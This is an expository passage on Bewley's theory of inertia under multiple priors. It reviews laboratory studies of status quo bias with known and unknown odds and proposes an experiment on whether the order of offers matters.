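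Suppose two farmers can each produce any (x, y) with x² + y² = 200, where x and y are what they get in states 1 and 2. Both have priors from 0.4 to 0.6 and care only about their expected payoff. A farmer working alone may choose anything from (11.77, 7.84) to (7.84, 11.77), because no option in that range is better than another under every prior.

If the farmers happen to choose opposite ends of the range, they produce a total of 19.61 in each state. If they instead both produced (10, 10) and then swapped 1.96 claims, one would have (11.96, 8.04) and the other (8.04, 11.96). Each would have 0.19 more in every state than in the first case, even though their priors are identical.

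If both had chosen (11.77, 7.84), they would have had nothing to gain from trade. Their preferences don't determine which of these situations they are in, because each farmer could reasonably have chosen either end. Chambers and Melkonyan assume that people make this choice without expecting to trade later.

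## Laboratory subjects asked to give up a gamble

Bewley argued mainly that inertia is rational. He left the question of whether people show it to experiments, and sketched one himself.

### A photograph of a stranger

In Bewley's proposed test, the experimenter shows subjects a photograph of someone whose age they don't know but the experimenter can verify, then offers them a series of lotteries whose payoffs depend on that age. Once a subject accepts a lottery, the experimenter offers each later one in exchange for the one the subject holds. The experimenter fixes the list of offers beforehand and tells the subjects that their choices won't change it. At the end they learn the true age, and the last lottery they accepted pays out. Some payoffs must be negative, so the experimenter may have to pay subjects a fixed fee to take part. The stakes should be large enough to interest them but small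 enough that an extra dollar is always worth about the same to them.

Suppose state 1 is that the person is over 40, and the offers include A = (10, −4), B = (−4, 10) and (9, −5), all in dollars. The theory's prediction depends on the version of inertia. Under the loose version, which covers any offer the subject hadn't planned for, each lottery a subject accepts must beat the previous one under every prior in one fixed set. A subject who swapped A for B and then B for (9, −5) would refute this, because the first swap requires every prior to give state 1 a probability below 0.5 and the second requires a probability above about 0.54.

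Under the strict version, subjects have to compare a new offer with the lottery they hold only if the offer is a complete surprise. Subjects who know that a series of offers is coming aren't surprised, so the theory implies only that any lottery they accept will beat having no lottery under every prior. They may well swap A for B. Bewley expects their choices to look much like those of someone who ranks lotteries by their worst case. Only irregular or indeterminate choices would favour his theory over worst-case ranking.

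He found it hard to imagine how an experimenter could produce true surprise. It might work once, if the subject believed that the first lottery was the only one, but by the third offer they would expect a fourth. He suggested instead looking for people who already have different starting positions. For example, an experimenter could offer to buy and sell small insurance contracts against job loss, and see whether people who might lose their jobs will pay as much for them as people with nothing at stake ask. He admitted that this would also have many ambiguities.

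A subject with a single prior would also pass the photograph test, so the list of lotteries needs pairs such as (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1). Anyone with a single prior prefers at least one of these two lotteries to nothing, while someone with priors from 0.4 to 0.6 refuses both.

A search found no studies that ran this test or otherwise varied the order of exchange offers. Experimenters have instead given people a gamble and asked whether they would exchange it.

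### A gamble that pays $10 or $4

*The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2015) is the most direct test of Bewley's explanation for inertia. In the experiment, 143 undergraduates at New York University made 15 choices between a gamble that paid $10 or $4 and various alternatives. Nine other questions, mixed in with these, kept that gamble from standing out. After a break with some unpaid questions, each subject received a card saying that they now owned the $10-or-$4 gamble. For each of the same alternatives, they then chose whether to keep their gamble or switch. One question, picked at random from the two parts, determined their pay.

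Each gamble depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. In bags with known odds, half the chips were of each colour. For a bag with unknown odds, the experimenters set the number of white chips out of 100 only when it was time to pay, using the two decimals of the Dow Jones index. In pilot sessions they had filled the bag beforehand without saying how, and many subjects had tried to guess its contents from the stakes on offer.

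The experiment had four versions, which differed in whether subjects knew the odds of the gamble they owned and of the ones they could switch to. The last column of the table gives Bewley's prediction for a simple case, in which the alternative is another $10-or-$4 gamble plus a bonus.

| Odds of owned gamble | Odds of alternative | Subjects | Effect of owning the gamble on the chance of choosing it | Bonus that Bewley's agent needs |
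|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 33 | +4 points (not significant) | Any |
| Known | Unknown | 43 | +12 points | Over $0.60 |
| Unknown | Known | 31 | +10 points | Over $0.60 |
| Unknown | Unknown | 36 | +1 point (not significant) | Over $1.20 |

The predictions assume that the chance of a white chip from an unknown bag ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 across the agent's priors, and that its beliefs about one bag don't affect its beliefs about another. The gamble is worth $7 with known odds and between $6.40 and $7.60 with unknown odds, depending on the prior. If both bags are unknown, then under at least one prior the agent's own gamble is worth $7.60 and the alternative $6.40, so the bonus has to cover the full $1.20 difference.

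Three of the four results fit Bewley's model. In the two versions where ownership mattered, subjects wanted about 5% to 6% more in expected payoff before they would give up their gamble. But when both bags were unknown, where the model predicts the strongest reluctance, ownership made almost no difference, and the estimate is precise enough to make an effect as large as 12 points unlikely. All subjects chose first without owning a gamble, so some of the effect could be a general drift towards the $10-or-$4 gamble. However, that drift should have appeared in all four versions.

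The mismatch depends on what the agent believes about the two bags. Maltz and Romagnoli prove that reluctance with one unknown bag implies reluctance with two, but they assume that the set of priors is symmetric, extending equally far in every direction from a uniform prior. If each prior instead gave both bags the same chance of a white chip, two $10-or-$4 gambles would be worth the same under every prior, and any bonus would be enough to make the agent switch. A subject might hold such priors if their only doubt were whether the decimals of stock indices tend to be high or low. A small gap would remain for alternatives with different prizes. Nobody asked the subjects whether they thought about the bags this way.

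Maltz and Romagnoli suggest instead that people find it hard to compare unlike things, and keep what they have when the comparison is hard. Two gambles with unknown odds are alike, but a gamble with known odds is unlike one with unknown odds. As further evidence, they note that people show no bias when they exchange money for money, but ask more for a gamble they own than they would pay for it, even if they know the odds. Bewley's model can't explain this price gap when the odds are known, because all his agent's priors agree on those odds. Their 2017 working paper, *Status Quo Bias under Uncertainty*, reports the same four results and gives the same explanation.

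### Tickets for an unknown urn

Before that, Roca, Hogarth and Maule (2006) had studied people who owned a gamble with unknown odds, in *Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias*. In their first experiment, 180 students at Leeds imagined that they could win £10 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of Ellsberg's two urns. One urn held equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other held them in unknown proportions.

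| Situation | Students | Chose or kept the unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice between the urns | 72 | 28 (39%) |
| Already held a ticket for the unknown urn | 41 | 24 (59%) |
| Held the ticket and had already picked a colour | 67 | 50 (75%) |

Most people avoided the unknown urn when they had a free choice, but most kept it when they already had a ticket for it. Ortoleva's agent could do the same, since it gives up its status quo only for an option that is better under every prior.

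The results fit Bewley's model less well than they seem to. His agent would never exchange the unknown urn for the known one. The exchange would be an improvement only if every prior put the chance of winning with the unknown urn below one half, and in that case the agent would have bet on the other colour. Yet 17 people in each group of ticket holders made the exchange. The model also doesn't explain why picking a colour first should matter. Roca and colleagues suspect that regret is the cause, since someone who has already chosen red will feel worse if they give up the ticket and a red ball is drawn.

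In two further experiments, ten people in each session could win real money by playing out one of their choices. The urns now held red, blue and yellow balls, and in the third experiment the researchers described the same gambles as investments. Some students had a free choice, some received tickets for gambles with unknown odds, and others picked one such ticket themselves before hearing about the exchange.

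| Share choosing or keeping the unknown odds | Free choice | Received tickets | Picked their own ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 (78 students) | 43% | 52% | 71% |
| Experiment 3 (86 students) | 35% | 47% | 59% |

In both experiments, the difference between free choice and picking one's own ticket was statistically significant, but the difference between free choice and receiving tickets was not. Each student also made the choices with and without a ticket. Most chose the same way both times, and at least 73% of the inconsistent choices in every group favored keeping what they had.

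### Ten cents to switch

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification*, Sautua (2016) tested two of Maltz and Romagnoli's four cases and got different results. His subjects, nearly all of them students in Los Angeles, picked one of two gambles that each paid $10 or nothing. For 51 of them, the gambles were two identical dice with an even chance of winning. For the other 49, they were two bags of red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Each subject could then switch to the other die or bag and receive an extra $0.10.

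Many people turned down the ten cents even with dice, and more did so with bags. Bewley's theory can explain the difference between the groups but not the reluctance to switch dice. The results are also a problem for the idea that dissimilarity causes the bias, because it is hard to think of two more similar gambles.

Bewley's agent may also have had no reason to hesitate over the bags. An assistant decided how many red balls to put in each bag by drawing a number from 0 to 10 from a cup in front of the subjects. Someone who trusts this procedure knows that the chance of winning is one half for either bag. For this reason, Sautua gives the agent a single prior when he works out what the worst-case rule predicts. By the same reasoning, Bewley's agent should have taken the ten cents. The model explains the result only if people treat a bag filled at random as having unknown odds.

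Of these studies, Sautua's comes closest to a series of offers. After deciding whether to switch, subjects could replace their $10 gamble with two $5 gambles, one on each die or bag. For Bewley's agent, splitting is like moving half its stake to the other bag, so an agent that wouldn't switch bags shouldn't want to split either. But more people split with bags than with dice, and most of the extra splitters had just refused to switch. A dislike of risk could explain why people split, but not why they did so more often with bags. In the last stage, subjects received new information, either different odds for the dice or a practice draw from each bag. Those with bags were more likely than those with dice to keep splitting.

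Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether a different order would have changed what they ended up with.

### Other reasons for keeping a gamble

People may keep what they have for reasons unrelated to priors. The best-known explanation is loss aversion, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to what they own and give more weight to losses. Maltz and Romagnoli work out what this would mean for their subjects, using an earlier estimate that a loss counts 3.4 times as much as an equal gain. In their calculation, a gamble's score is its expected payoff, plus the average gain, minus 3.4 times the average loss.

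Suppose the choice is between the $10-or-$4 gamble and one that pays $7 or $6, all with known odds. Someone who owns neither and compares outcomes with a typical $7 scores them 3.4 and 4.8, and so picks the $7-or-$6 gamble. Someone who owns the $10-or-$4 gamble compares every outcome with what that gamble might have paid. Their own gamble still scores 3.4, but the other scores only 1.8, so they keep what they have. Over all 15 questions, the model predicts about 1.5 such reversals per subject. When all the odds were known, subjects averaged 0.39, which is not significantly different from zero.

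Other researchers, however, have found a status quo bias when the odds are known. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2020), in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, had each subject choose once between lotteries, two of which had the same expected payoff but different risks. Of 74 people who chose between those two without first being given either, 34% chose the riskier one. Of 59 people who had first received the riskier one in an envelope, 61% kept it.

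The second group also had a third option, a worse version of the safer lottery. A fairer comparison is with 78 people who saw all three lotteries but owned none of them. Of these, 45% chose the riskier lottery and 54% chose the safer one. Among the owners, 37% chose the safer one, a difference that just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.059). No set of priors can explain the effect, whatever its size, because the subjects knew all the probabilities. Laziness doesn't seem to explain it either, since only one owner mentioned convenience as a reason. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou show that a form of loss aversion can explain the switch towards the riskier lottery.

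Fear of regret is another possible cause of inertia, and it too can operate when people know the odds. Someone who switches and loses may think that they would have won if they had done nothing. In *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, Sautua (2017) ran an experiment to separate fear of regret from indecision caused by unknown odds. Sautua compared gambles with known and unknown odds and concluded that the two causes were equally important. On that estimate, Bewley's mechanism accounts for only part of the inertia.

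People may also keep the status quo to avoid a difficult choice. Dean (2008), in *Status Quo Bias in Large and Small Choice Sets*, had subjects choose a lottery, which then became the status quo for a second choice. They kept it more often when the second menu was longer, even if the added lotteries were clearly worse than others already on the menu. Dean's explanation is that the number of options overwhelms people. Bewley's agent wouldn't do this, because an option that beats its status quo under every prior still does when worse options are added.

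To reduce this problem, Dean suggests splitting a large menu into a series of smaller choices. That might help people who feel overwhelmed, but for anyone who behaves like Bewley's agent, the result would depend on which options came first.

Looking through options takes effort too. In *Choosing to search*, Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2025) showed online participants ten strings of 50 symbols. The more hash signs a string contained, the more it was worth. In one version, 92 people could take $1.40 instead of looking at the strings. They turned down the money in about 81.5% of the problems. It is odd that they ever took it, since a string picked without counting would have paid about $2 on average, though it might have paid less than $1.40.

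In another version, chance determined whether people received the $1.40 or had to choose a string. The 147 people in this group made better choices among the strings than 65 people who had never heard of the $1.40. Chadd and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, arguing that people who know about the $1.40 search harder to avoid ending up with less. So an option that people can no longer have can still affect their choices as a point of comparison, an effect that unanimity among priors would not produce.

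These explanations make different predictions about when the bias should appear and what should reduce it.

| Explanation | Bias when all odds are known? | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity among priors | No | Telling people the unknown odds |
| Loss aversion | Yes | Offers with smaller possible losses compared with the gamble they own |
| Regret | Yes | Not revealing how the rejected gamble turned out |
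| Too many options | Yes | A shorter menu |
| Search costs | Yes | Making the value of each option easy to see |

Several of these explanations could apply to the same person. Telling subjects the odds halfway through an experiment would be the cleanest test of Bewley's explanation. If a subject refuses a small bonus to switch between two bags with unknown contents, and still refuses after seeing that each holds 50 white and 50 black chips, disagreement among priors was not the reason, or not the only one.

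### Changing the order

The order in which A and B are offered matters only if a person accepts whichever comes first and then treats it as their status quo when the other arrives. Testing whether people will make a single exchange therefore doesn't test order dependence. An experimenter who hands people a gamble skips the first step and chooses the status quo for them. In Maltz and Romagnoli's experiment, the status quo also stayed the same throughout, because subjects compared every alternative with the same $10-or-$4 gamble, whatever they had answered to the previous question.

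Someone who won't give up a gamble they were given might still treat one they just accepted as provisional, and compare the next offer with what they had at the start. They would show inertia in a one-step test, yet the order of offers might make no difference to them. However, Roca and colleagues' subjects seemed more attached to tickets they had picked than to tickets they had received, although the difference was not significant in either experiment. If the effect is real, inertia could be stronger in a series of offers than in the one-step tests.

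An experiment could use Bewley's photograph to test whether order matters. One group would be offered A = (10, −4) and then (−3.5, 10.5), which is B plus 0.5 in each state, and another group would get them in the opposite order. Subjects with a single prior, or who ranked the lotteries by their worst case over priors from 0.4 to 0.6, would end up with the same lottery in either order. Subjects with those priors and the loose version of inertia would keep whichever came first, because the extra 0.5 is much less than the 2.8 they would need to give up A. Under the strict version, subjects who expected both offers could plan for either lottery, so order need not matter.

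Maltz and Romagnoli's explanation predicts no effect of order here, because both lotteries are bets on the same stranger's age and are therefore not dissimilar. Their result for two unknown bags is the closest existing evidence for this case, and it is discouraging for Bewley's theory. But their subjects chose between separate bags, while A and B are opposite bets on one event. A subject who gave both bags the same odds under every prior could still be unable to rank A and B.

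The experiment wouldn't have to be large. Suppose accepting a lottery made people 12 percentage points more likely to end up with it, as owning a gamble did in one version of Maltz and Romagnoli's experiment. The two groups would then differ by about 24 points in how often they ended up with A, and about 65 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

An effect of order would not by itself show that people have several priors, since loss aversion could also make them keep the lottery they accepted first. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter could repeat the test with a fair coin in place of the photograph. Bewley's agent would end up with (−3.5, 10.5) in either order, because that lottery is worth 3.5 and A is worth 3. A person who counted gains and losses separately for heads and tails would still keep A if it came first, even if they weighted losses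 only a fifth more than gains.
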